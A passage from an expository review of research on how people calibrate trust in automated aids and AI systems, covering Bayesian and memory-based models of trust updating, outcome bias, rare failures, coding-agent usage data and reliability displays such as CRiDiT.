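Benk and Sokol borrow Savage's idea of a *small world*, a decision whose possible states and consequences are all known. An unknown failure rate that someone could in principle discover, like the diagnostic aid's, still belongs to a small world. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful there. In a *large world*, people may not know all their options or even their goals. Nobody can then say which of the AI's outputs were correct, and the AI may change what the user wants, which changes the standard for judging it. Trusting the tool is only one way of coping with uncertainty. The hiker could instead follow a rule she made in advance, or take a small, reversible step. Benk and Sokol would like AI systems to help people work out their goals, options and strategies,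 rather than produce an answer to accept or reject.

Savage called the idea of planning one's whole life down to the last detail "ridiculous". He has been cited as making a broader claim, that it is ridiculous to apply his theory outside small worlds. He thought people have to cut their problems down to small worlds to solve them at all, and he could give no general rule for how to do it.

The best reply to Benk and Sokol is probably that trust should attach to a particular function, which Lee and See called functional specificity. The hiker had reason to trust the tool about distance but not about shelter. If her trust had been calibrated in this sense, she would have known that she still had to account for the storm herself. Calibration wouldn't have shown her that she should wait, and an experiment that records only whether people accept an answer can't measure whether they asked the right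 question. But a tool that suggests options can leave out the safest one, so people who use it as Benk and Sokol recommend will still need some idea of how often that happens.

Benk and Sokol also consider the reply that calibration only needs a better formal basis, such as the framework of Guo and colleagues. They answer that the framework works only once somebody has defined the decision problem. By their account, Hullman and colleagues therefore accept that studies without a fully specified decision problem should describe what people do and not call it mistaken. Benk and Sokol think this restriction rules out the most interesting cases. They would judge a decision by whether its structure reflected the person's goals and whether she chose a suitable strategy, though they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

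Their criticism has little force against the diagnostic aid as long as later tests can show whether a diagnosis was right. It has much more force if a patient asks the same system whether to have an operation, because the answer may depend on what she is willing to risk and on treatments that nobody has mentioned.

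## How people learn a system's reliability

A user who records her checks can estimate an aid's failure rate with a formula, but most people keep no record and form an impression as they go. Experimenters study this by asking people to rate their trust after every trial and comparing the ratings with what the machine did. Participants usually find out after each trial whether the machine was right, which makes learning easier than under selective feedback.

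### Trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant

John Lee, an engineering psychologist, and Neville Moray ran the best-known experiments of this kind. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the first, from 1992. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked. A pump failed to respond accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40, and trust fell sharply both times.

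Lee (1992), in his thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a fault affects trust over several trials. An ideal learner would also recover slowly, so a slow recovery doesn't by itself show that operators hold a fault against the system for too long. Suppose an ideal learner starts with a uniform prior and sees 25 trials without a fault, so that her estimate of the failure rate is 1/27, or 3.7%. A fault on trial 26 raises it to 2/28, or 7.1%, and it takes another 26 clean trials to bring it back to 3.7%. She would have seen only 13 of those by the start of trial 40.

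In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that people tended to use an automatic controller when they trusted it more than their own ability to do the job, and to take over when they trusted themselves more. In Lee's thesis, a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers. The biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation.

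Comparing trust in an aid with self-confidence is sensible if both are accurate. But someone who is right 70% of the time and thinks she is right 90% of the time will reject an aid that she correctly believes is right 85% of the time. This is disuse, even though her trust in the aid is perfectly calibrated. Self-confidence can be very inaccurate, at least on hard questions. In the 2026 experiments on AI assistants by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

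### The first failure

Some researchers think that a machine's first failure damages trust more than later failures do. They call this the *first-failure effect*. The evidence is mixed. In a 2012 experiment by Manzey and two colleagues, participants saw a decision aid succeed about 20 times and fail once or twice, and their trust fell sharply after the failures. With so few failures, the experiment could hardly show whether the first one did more damage than later ones would.

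In 1996 Muir and Moray reported that trust in a simulated pasteuriser's automation fell at any sign of incompetence, but this result may not be reliable. Jieun Lee repeated their study with a newly programmed plant in a 2020 thesis at the University of Tsukuba. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1996 study, published by Lee and others in 2021, and records it as a failure, with data patterns inconsistent with the original ones.

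Yang and colleagues' experiment is a weak test of the first-failure effect. Their 75 participants each did 40 trials with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, so each participant saw about 12, 8 or 4 failures. If the first failure reduced trust much more than later ones, the average failure should have reduced trust more in the 90% group, where the first was one of only four. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on how much trust changed after each trial, although an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

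A first-failure effect could be rational. Suppose a user with a uniform prior over the failure rate sees a diagnostic aid make 50 correct diagnoses, then an error, then 50 more correct diagnoses and another error. The first error raises her estimate of the failure rate from 1.9% to 3.8%, and the second raises it from 1.9% to 2.9%, about half as much. The first error has a much larger effect on a user who thought the aid might be perfect.

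Failures also change trust more than successes do, which researchers often call a *negativity bias*. An ideal learner would respond similarly. Suppose she expects a system to be right with probability m, and her prior and the system's record together count as D cases. One more success raises m by (1 − m)/(D + 1), and one more failure lowers it by m/(D + 1). If she expects the system to be right 80% of the time, a failure should therefore lower her estimate four times as much as a success raises it.

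In Yang and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice lowered trust 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as correct advice raised it in otherwise similar trials. An ideal learner who expected the aid to be right about three quarters of the time would show the same ratio. The asymmetry alone is therefore not evidence of bias unless people give failures more weight than an ideal learner with the same expectations would.

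### A model with personal learning rates

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) built a model of trust that resembles Bayesian updating but allows for people weighing successes and failures differently. They tested it on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' photographs. The participants had help from an automated detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials.

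In the model, a person's trust after each trial follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and the predicted rating is its mean, α/(α + β). A success adds s to α, and a failure adds a different amount, f, to β. Both amounts vary from person to person, so the model describes each person with four numbers: s, f, and the starting values of α and β.

Suppose she starts with α = 60 and β = 40, so her trust is 60%. Suppose also that s is 20 and f is 50, gains that Guo and Yang use in an illustration. A success raises her trust to 80/120, or 67%. If the next trial is a failure, her trust falls to 80/170, or 47%. After 40 successes and 10 failures in total, α is 860, β is 540 and her trust is 61%. One more failure lowers it only to 59%, because each new trial is a small part of a long record.

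An ideal learner would give successes and failures equal gains. Her trust would then approach the system's true reliability, r, as her experience grew. In Guo and Yang's model, trust approaches

rs/(rs + (1 − r)f)

which equals r only if the gains are equal (or the system always succeeds or always fails). With s = 20 and f = 50, a person who uses a 90% reliable system for years will settle at about 78%. More experience makes her opinion firmer without making it more accurate. Guo and Yang estimated that f was larger than s for most participants.

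This suggests that people will trust a system somewhat less than its reliability warrants, even when they learn the result of every case. The ratings in Yang and colleagues' experiment fit this prediction. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 out of 100 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. Trust followed the differences between the aids quite well, but each average was below the aid's reliability. This isn't firm evidence of undertrust, because the scale ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", and a participant who chose 82 may not have meant a probability of 82%.

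Guo and Yang's model predicted participants' ratings fairly accurately, with an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. To predict one participant's ratings, they estimated typical parameters from the other 38, adjusted them using her first ten ratings, and then gave the model one more of her ratings every ten trials. The average error was 0.101 for Lee and Moray's trust model and 0.139 for the Optimo model, after Guo and Yang altered both to use only the drones' performance. When they gave their own model a new rating every 25 trials instead of every ten, its error rose to 0.085.

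Guo and Yang did not compare their model with a very simple prediction, such as that a person's trust will stay at the level she last reported, which makes these figures harder to judge. That prediction might also do well, because most participants' trust settled after the early trials. The model did poorly for some people, including a group Guo and Yang call "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and four participants who reported very low trust almost throughout.

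Guo and Yang assume that the system's ability stays constant. The model weights old trials as heavily as new ones, so it describes someone who would be slow to notice that a system had changed.

### A model based on remembered cases

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) presents a model based on the fact that memories fade. The model stores each experience as a case that records what the person saw, what they chose and what happened. To predict how a system will do next, it retrieves similar cases and averages their outcomes. It has no special mechanism for trust.

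Cases count for more if they are recent, frequent or similar to the present one. A case's *activation*, which measures how easily it comes to mind, is

log(Σ t^(−0.5)) + noise

where the sum covers every time the person met the case, and t is how long ago that was. In the simplest version, with no noise and with equally similar cases, each experience gets a weight proportional to 1/√t. Something that happened four trials ago then counts half as much as something that happened one trial ago, and something from 100 trials ago counts a tenth as much.

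The order of events therefore affects the estimate. Suppose a system has failed once in 100 trials. The estimated failure rate is about 5.4% if the failure was on the latest trial and about 0.5% if it was on the first. An ideal learner who believed the system hadn't changed would give the same estimate in both cases. Favouring recent evidence is reasonable if the system may have changed, but the model does so even when there is no reason to suspect a change.

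Lebiere and colleagues applied the model to a search task in which people looked for a red circle in an aerial image. On each trial they could ask an automated aid, which pointed towards the target at once but was right only 70% of the time, or a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. Before choosing, they saw how old the aid's data were, how many sensors had detected the target, or both. The aid failed whenever its data were more than 24 hours old or came from only one sensor, so someone who saw both could in principle have learned exactly when it would fail.

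The model did not learn this rule perfectly. Given both facts, it chose the aid on about 82% of trials, although the aid was right on only 70%. It averages over similar cases, so it blurs a sharp boundary such as 24 hours. An ideal learner that considered such rules would eventually find the boundary.

The model's estimates of the aid's reliability ranged from 77% to 81%, depending on what information it had, and the average ratings of 16 human participants ranged from 74% to 82%. Lebiere and colleagues left the model's memory settings at their standard values, but they had used the same human data to develop the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

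The model's estimates and people's ratings of the aid's reliability were both above the true 70%, probably because both used the aid mostly when it looked promising. When the model chose the aid, it was right 77% to 82% of the time, close to the model's estimates. If people's ratings arose the same way, they reflected the aid's reliability in the cases where people had used it and were too high for the other cases.

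In a further simulation, Lebiere and colleagues added failures to the aid. With only one of the two facts, the model chose the commander 40% of the time when they scattered the extra failures throughout the trials and 49% of the time when they concentrated them in the first third. Concentrating them in the middle third had about the same effect as scattering them. Early failures therefore mattered most, even though the model gives more weight to recent events, because it had few memories of good outcomes to offset them. Lebiere and colleagues had not tested this prediction on people.

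### Judging a machine by how things turned out

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, trust also depended on whether participants' final answers were right and whether they could have answered correctly without the aid. Participants first saw 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people. In each of 40 trials, they then chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, and chose again. Afterward they learned whether their final answer was right, which let them work out whether the aid had been right.

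| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

*Outcome bias* means judging a decision or an adviser by the result. In one study, when participants were right at first and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the bad advice and by 3.7 if they ignored it, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. When the advice was correct, the final outcome made no significant difference to their trust.

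Yang and colleagues did not randomly assign people to accept or ignore the advice, so something else could explain part of this difference. People probably accept advice more often when their trust is high, and an ideal learner with more trust also loses more of it after a failure. But this explains only a modest difference. With equally long records, someone who expected the aid to be right 80% of the time would have a drop in trust about 14% larger than someone who expected 70%, while the observed drop was about 35% larger.

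The *contrast effect* is a tendency to judge something by comparing it with something else, in this case the participant's own performance. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it saved participants from a wrong answer and by 1.2 points when they already had the right one. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when they had been right and by 4.2 points when they had been wrong, but this difference could be due to chance.

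Yang and colleagues regard both effects as irrational, but the contrast effect may be defensible. If some pictures are harder than others, getting a hard one right is stronger evidence of an aid's ability than getting an easy one right, and a participant's own mistake is a sign that the picture was hard. Someone deciding whether to use the aid also cares most about how well it does on the pictures she gets wrong. This defence doesn't work for the outcome bias. People probably give in to bad advice more often on hard pictures, where a mistake is weaker evidence against the aid, yet they lost more trust in it when they had given in.

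### When failures are rare

The machines in these experiments failed often. Rarer failures can cause a different problem, which psychologists have studied with simple gambles. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev reported an experiment in which 100 students either read a description of two options or learned about them by drawing as many sample outcomes as they liked. One choice was between losing 3 units for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the probabilities, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who drew samples. Choosing the gamble over the certain loss resembles accepting a diagnosis instead of checking it.

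The samplers behaved as if the rare loss were less likely than it was, partly because they took few samples, typically about 15 over both options. With seven draws from the risky option, 48% of people would never see the loss. The same can happen to users of automation. If an aid is wrong in 3% of cases and many users check 20 diagnoses each, the average observed failure rate will be close to 3%, but 54% of them will see no errors. Those who treat that record as the aid's true failure rate will accept diagnoses they should check.

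Researchers have argued about whether small samples are the whole explanation. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar replied in 2006 that sampling error could account for the original results even if people did not underweight the rare events they had seen. Other researchers then made sure that people saw each outcome about as often as its probability implied, and some still found that people chose differently when they learned the odds from experience than when they read a description of them. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Dirk Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the main cause of this difference but not the only one.

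People may underestimate the importance of rare failures partly because they give more weight to recent events. If they rely mostly on their last ten cases, an error that occurs in 3% of cases will be absent from those ten about 74% of the time. This could also reconcile the finding that failures lower trust more than successes raise it with the finding that people act as if rare failures hardly matter. Someone can react strongly to every failure she sees and still trust the system too much most of the rest of the time, because the last failure was long ago.

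### Learning from an assistant that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people can learn an adviser's reliability by talking to it. In each experiment, the adviser argued for assigned answers to five questions and always disagreed with the participant on the last one. The table shows the share of participants who then adopted the adviser's answer.

| Adviser | Participants' view of the last question | Feedback | Adviser right on first four | Right on two of four | Wrong on all four |
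|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| AI | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| AI | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| AI | Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| AI, one-line hint only | Confident and correct | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| AI, one-line hint only | Confident and correct | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| AI | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
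| Another participant | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first row comes from 123 students and the second from 128. The next four come from the experiment with 420 students, who were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. The last two come from 386 adults recruited online, some of whom acted as advisers.

Without feedback, an AI's record made no significant difference to how many people it persuaded, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. Among the 97 students in the third experiment who had a conversation without feedback, a rough 95% interval for the advantage of a good record runs from −30 to +10 percentage points. That is far below the 46-point advantage among students who had feedback.

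Even with feedback, 61% of unsure students followed an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four. An ideal learner with a uniform prior would give it a one-in-six chance of being right the next time, and would treat its disagreement as a reason to keep her own answer. But the students had probably used AI assistants before. Someone whose earlier experience was equivalent to seeing nine right answers out of ten would still give the assistant a 64% chance (9/14) of being right. On average, the students' confidence in their own answers implied about a 60% chance of being right, so a student with that experience could reasonably have switched to the assistant's answer.

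Participants seem to have trusted the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the adults who disagreed with it on their first question, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and that people mostly lose it rather than build it. Human advisers gained little from a good record, perhaps because they explained themselves badly. When arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

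In the second experiment, students without feedback often resisted false arguments on the first four questions, which they felt sure about. When the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded 83% if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. But resisting did not make them more wary on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, to learn a system's failure rate, people have to both notice its errors and treat them as evidence that it is unreliable.

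The participants had no financial reason to be right, and they had only five short conversations with an adviser that often deliberately argued for a falsehood. Ordinary assistants make fewer mistakes, which makes their reliability harder to learn. Even someone who always learns the truth has about a two-thirds chance of seeing no errors in four conversations with an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time.

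### Experienced users of coding agents

Experiments last an hour or a few days, while many people now use AI systems at work for months. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, with data on Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Users can approve the agent's actions one at a time or let it proceed automatically. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

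These changes could mean that people are learning that the agent deserves more trust and stepping in when it goes wrong, or that they are becoming careless. A user who approves everything in advance has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action, instead of refusing to approve it. Some of the rise in interruptions may therefore come from a change in how people supervise rather than from closer attention.

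How often users approve or interrupt an agent's work doesn't show whether their trust is calibrated unless the agent's error rate is also known. Suppose new users interrupt 5% of turns, and the agent makes a mistake in 10%. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, but they give the agent harder work, and it makes a mistake in 30%. Even if every interruption catches a mistake, experienced users catch only 30% of the mistakes, while new users catch 50%. If the agent made mistakes in only 10% of the experienced users' turns, the same interruption rate could catch 90% of them.

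Comparing new users with experienced ones can be misleading because people who had bad results may have stopped using the agent. Those who reached 750 sessions could have been more trusting, or luckier, from the start. To learn whether their trust was justified, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and have someone independently check a random sample of the work they accepted.

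## Telling users how reliable a system is

A designer could spare people much of this slow learning by telling them how often the system fails. Some designers publish an overall figure or show the system's confidence in each answer, while others prompt people only when they seem to be relying on the system too much or too little. These methods are fairly easy to use in a laboratory, where the experimenter has usually set the failure rate. A designer who doesn't know the rate needs a substitute for it.

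### Choosing a statistic

The same test record can yield several accurate statistics, and some are much easier to use than others. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three ways of describing an automated threat detector. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones steady while checking the drones' photographs for a threat, which was a person. Each task had its own display, and students could see only one display at a time. The detector announced "Danger" when it recognised a threat and otherwise stayed silent. Students could accept its judgement or switch displays to check. Each student used a poor detector for 50 trials and a good one for another 50. In each set, 15 trials contained a threat.

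| What the students learned | Poor detector | Good detector | Silences they left unchecked (poor, good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 74% | 90% | 47%, 80% |
| Predictive values: share of alerts, and of silences, that are right | 54% and 92% | 78% and 97% | 84%, 91% |
| Share of threats it detects, and of clear sites where it stays silent | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% | 38%, 60% |

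Students who knew the predictive values averaged 11.0 points out of 15 with the poor detector and 12.2 with the good one. Those who knew the overall share of correct verdicts did almost as well, with 10.6 and 12.2. Those who knew the detection and correct-rejection rates averaged 9.9 and 11.4. This last group looked away from the steering display more often and so steered worse, though all three groups were about equally good at finding threats. The choice of statistic changed what students did without significantly changing their ratings of trust.

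When the detector is silent, a student wants to know how likely it is to be right, and a predictive value gives that probability. She could calculate it from the detection and correct-rejection rates only if she also knew the base rate, which Du and colleagues did not give her.

Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as the "gold standard" for behaviour, by which a student whose detector is right in 92% of its silences should leave about 92% of them unchecked. That is probability matching, but if she can't tell one silence from another, she should check all of them or none, depending on the points. The poor detector missed a threat in 2 of its 26 silences, and finding one was worth at most 5 points, so a check could gain her at most about 0.38 points on average. If looking away from the steering lost her more than that, she should never have checked a silence. The total scores suggest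 that it did, in which case even the students who were told the predictive values checked too often, though they came closest to the best policy.

Students may have been sensible to check the poor detector's alerts as often as they did. Du and colleagues thought they checked far too often, because they reported only 18% to 33% of these alerts without looking, although 54% were right. But reporting a false alarm scored nothing, while looking and finding no threat scored 5 points. If a look took three seconds, checking would gain about 1.5 points per alert from the poor detector, before any loss in steering, and nothing from the good one.

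The experimenters had fixed the number of errors in advance, so their figures were exact. A manufacturer is more likely to have detection and correct-rejection rates from a test, and can't turn them into predictive values without knowing how common threats are where people will use the device. Predictive values are the most useful statistics, but they are also the most likely to be wrong when a detector is moved to a new place. The good detector's alerts are right 78% of the time when 30% of sites contain a threat, but only about 8% would be right at a checkpoint where the rate is 1%.

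Vague figures may not help either. Du and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which Bagheri and Jamieson told participants that an automated monitor caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of malfunctions. These participants showed no sign of better trust or performance than people in an earlier study who had no such information.

### Confidence in each answer

Users can't tell from an overall reliability figure which answers to doubt. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter compared people who knew only a decision aid's overall reliability with people who also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. People who saw the changing confidence calibrated their trust better, according to *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023). *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer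 and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 papers, reports that participants were told, as a cover story, that the aid used a neural network. The result shows that people can use good confidence information, but designers still have to produce it.

Many AI systems calculate a confidence figure, but it isn't necessarily the probability that the answer is right. Fukuchi and Yamada used an AI that reads distorted five-character codes. Its confidence was the product of the probabilities it gave to the five characters it chose. To estimate the AI's actual chance of being right, they had to fit a second model to images whose correct answers they knew. But in a pilot test, people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the raw confidence than when they saw the second model's estimates, perhaps because nearly all of those estimates were close to 0% or 100%.

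In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British participants the output of an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in pictures of skin lesions. Participants saw two scores from 0 to 100 for each picture. The melanoma score gave the AI's prediction. The reliability score measured how familiar the picture was, by comparing the network's internal response to it with its responses to training pictures. Neither score is the probability that the verdict is correct, and one can be high while the other is low, as in a case with a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11. Each participant also saw a case that the AI got wrong with great confidence. Everyone saw both scores, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

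A badly calibrated confidence display can do more harm than none. Suppose the diagnostic aid shows 99.5% confidence in nine tenths of its diagnoses and 92% in the rest. If these figures are right, the user should accept the first group and check the second, for an average loss of 0.55 units per case. But if 3% of the diagnoses marked 99.5% are wrong, the same policy loses 2.8 units per case. Without the display, she could have checked every diagnosis and lost 1 unit per case.

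A designer would need to check 598 diagnoses marked 99.5% confident, and find no errors, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate among such diagnoses is no higher than 0.5%. Every other confidence level would need its own set of checks, because showing confidence case by case replaces one unknown failure rate with several.

Experiments on misleading reliability figures have had mixed results. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which unreliable uncertainty cues led to over-trust. In another study, by Rechkemmer and a colleague, people who received false information about a system's reliability soon disregarded it and relied on the performance they observed. False figures are probably less dangerous when people learn the outcome of each case. When errors are found only by checking, misplaced confidence can also make people less likely to check.

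### Explaining a system's limitations

A designer can describe how a system fails without knowing how often it does. Ventura and colleagues tested this approach by varying what people learned about the melanoma AI before they used it. One group saw no examples of its predictions. Three other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction. Everyone then rated 15 cases, and the people who best estimated the AI's accuracy could earn a bonus.

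The warning had at most a modest effect. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases they had seen. After adjusting for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI, the group with the warning differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy, but did not differ reliably on a general trust questionnaire. The group with the warning also did not differ significantly from the group that saw the same mix of examples without it, so the warning may have contributed little.

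In the study by Ventura and colleagues, which of five sets of cases a person saw explained about 6% of the variation in trust ratings, and what they had learned beforehand from the introductions explained about 5%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases mattered much more, based on how far each person's trust was from the AI's measured performance. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in that distance, and the introductions only about 3% more. This comparison can mislead because the AI's performance differed between the sets. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70 whatever they saw, they would look perfectly calibrated if the AI was right in 70% of their cases and 20 points off if it was right in 50%. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in calibration, although nobody had learned anything.

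Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants did not learn the correct diagnoses. They also seem to have had trouble separating the questions about trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, since their ratings of the three had correlations between 0.87 and 0.93.

Information about limitations may help more when it tells people what to do. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues in which people learned what an automated vehicle could and couldn't do. Learning this increased trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, and reduced accidents with the less capable one. A driver who knows that her car can't handle a certain kind of road can take over when she reaches one. Someone who learns that blurring can change an AI's melanoma prediction might retake a blurred photograph, but she still doesn't know how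 much to trust the AI when the photograph is sharp.

### Prompting people only when they need it

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out that constantly watching a confidence display can increase workload, and people may stop paying attention to it. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) instead tried to detect when people were trusting a system too much and prompt them only then.

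Okamura and Yamada tested 116 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes at up to 30 points along a road. At each point, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in bad weather. The researchers designed the pictures so that people examining them would be right more than 75% of the time. Their program counted it as over-trust when someone chose the automatic inspection while it was less reliable than a person. If someone did this at the current point and at least one of the previous two, the program gave them a prompt, such as a red warning triangle or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

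The screen always showed the drone's current reliability. People who had only this indicator kept using automatic inspection after the weather turned bad, while people who also received prompts were significantly more likely to change their behaviour. One of the four types of prompt also made people significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them. Okamura (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, reports that the method also worked when periods of over-trust and under-trust alternated, and when people steered a drone continuously.

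The program could detect over-trust only because the experimenters had given it the drone's true reliability. Suppose a designer believes the automatic inspection is right 80% of the time in fog, when the true figure is 50%. The program will then treat it as better than a person, who is right 75% of the time, and won't prompt anyone to stop using it. If the program also corrects under-trust, it will discourage people who sensibly inspect the road themselves. It can also give bad prompts if the figure for human ability is wrong. A participant who could find potholes only 45% of the time would get prompts to stop using an inspection that was right 50% of the time.

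Fukuchi and Yamada's method predicts what a person will do, instead of waiting for her to make mistakes. They trained a neural network on the choices of 151 people, who decided whether to read each distorted code themselves or leave it to the AI. The network predicts how likely someone is to choose the AI if she sees its confidence and if she doesn't. The program compares both probabilities with the AI's estimated chance of reading the code correctly. It can leave out the confidence figure when showing it wouldn't bring the person's reliance much closer to that chance.

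In one case, the network predicted a 66% chance that a participant would choose the AI if she saw its confidence and a 35% chance if she didn't. The AI's estimated chance of success was 85%, so the program showed her the confidence figure. In a test with 52 new participants, the program could omit many of the figures without making people's choices noticeably worse. When a computer omitted figures at random, choices got worse as it omitted more.

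The method saves people from unnecessary messages, but its target is again probability matching. Participants read 84% of the codes correctly on their own. If a person has the same 84% chance of reading a code that the AI has a 70% chance of reading, she should always read it herself. The program would count her as perfectly calibrated if she left 70% of such codes to the AI, although she would get only about 74% right. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that the method leaves out human ability. The method also needs a good estimate of the AI's chance of success, which they could fit because they had the correct answers.

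### CRiDiT's two estimates

A chatbot's answers about law or finance are harder to score than answers about potholes or distorted codes. *CRiDiT* is designed to monitor trust in such a chatbot during use. It keeps one score between 0 and 1 for the user's trust and another for the chatbot's trustworthiness. If the user's score exceeds the chatbot's by more than a threshold, the program classifies her as over-trusting and warns her to verify the output. If her score is lower by more than the threshold, the program classifies her as under-trusting and tells her that the system performs well in general. The program can also instruct the chatbot, for example to explain or correct an answer.

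The user's score starts from a questionnaire. After that, whether she accepts the chatbot's answers has about 85% of the weight and her ratings have the rest, so the score is closer to a measure of reliance than of trust.

The chatbot's score starts at 0.925, its language model's result on MMLU, a general benchmark. The score then changes only when a hidden observer records an event, such as a correction or a flaw planted by the observer. The observer labels the event as positive or negative and gives it a severity from 0 to 1. A formula then divides a total weight of 1 among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". For the most severe flaw, these weights are about 0.05, 0.50 and 0.44. The program combines them with the earlier evidence using a version of Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for merging uncertain and conflicting evidence. The new score is the combined "trustworthy" weight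 plus half the combined "undecided" weight. One flaw of the highest severity lowers the starting score to about 0.73.

That figure doesn't mean that 73% of the chatbot's answers are right. The developers chose the weights during pilot sessions because the resulting changes in the score seemed plausible, and did not check the weights against measured error rates. The starting score comes from a general benchmark, which doesn't show how often a model makes mistakes in a particular legal or financial task.

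When 15 people tried the system on tasks in hiring, finance and law, their initial trust scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The program therefore classified all of them as under-trusting before they had seen any answers. *CRiDiT* acknowledges that its choice of starting score produced this result.

They also used pilots to set the thresholds, at 0.06 for law, 0.07 for finance and 0.08 for hiring. The threshold was lower for law so that the program would respond more readily where the risk was higher. But law had the lowest share of steps that called for action, at 64% compared with 82% for finance, because the gaps between the scores were smaller in the legal tasks.

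A fixed threshold for the gap between estimated and true reliability is a poor guide to whether a user should change her behaviour. Suppose a user of the diagnostic aid thinks it is right 99.5% of the time, but the true figure is 97%. The gap is only 0.025, so *CRiDiT* would classify her trust as well calibrated. Yet she accepts diagnoses she should check, and loses three times as much as she needs to. If she thinks the aid is right 60% of the time and the true figure is 90%, the gap is 0.3, but she should check every diagnosis either way. A threshold based on the losses from errors and checks would separate these cases.

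Closing the gap between the user's score and the chatbot's doesn't necessarily mean that the user's trust has improved. When a user seemed to trust the chatbot too much, correcting its answer narrowed the gap in all six cases, because the observer counted each correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour and raised its score towards the user's. In three of the six cases, the user's own score rose too. The program can also classify a user as over-trusting before she has seen the flawed answer, because the chatbot's score falls when the observer records a planted flaw.

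*CRiDiT* therefore moves the problem of the unknown failure rate from the user to the benchmark and the observer. The developers present the system as a testbed, not as proof that its interventions work. They propose that a future version either start from evidence about the task at hand or leave the user's trust unclassified until enough evidence has accumulated. The second option seems safer if nobody has tested the chatbot on that task. How much evidence is enough would still depend on the prior and on how harmful errors would be.

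### What the experiments can show

Wischnewski and colleagues found that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what their experiments can show. The most common method checks whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Suppose one aid is right 60% of the time and another 90%, but people expect 85% and 95%. They would pass this check even though they trust both aids too much.

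Wischnewski and colleagues think it is better to measure the correlation between trust and reliability, but this can miss the same error. If four aids are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and people expect 90%, 92%, 94% and 96%, the correlation is perfect. A display that produced these expectations would get a perfect score on this measure, although users of the worst aid would expect only a quarter of its actual errors.

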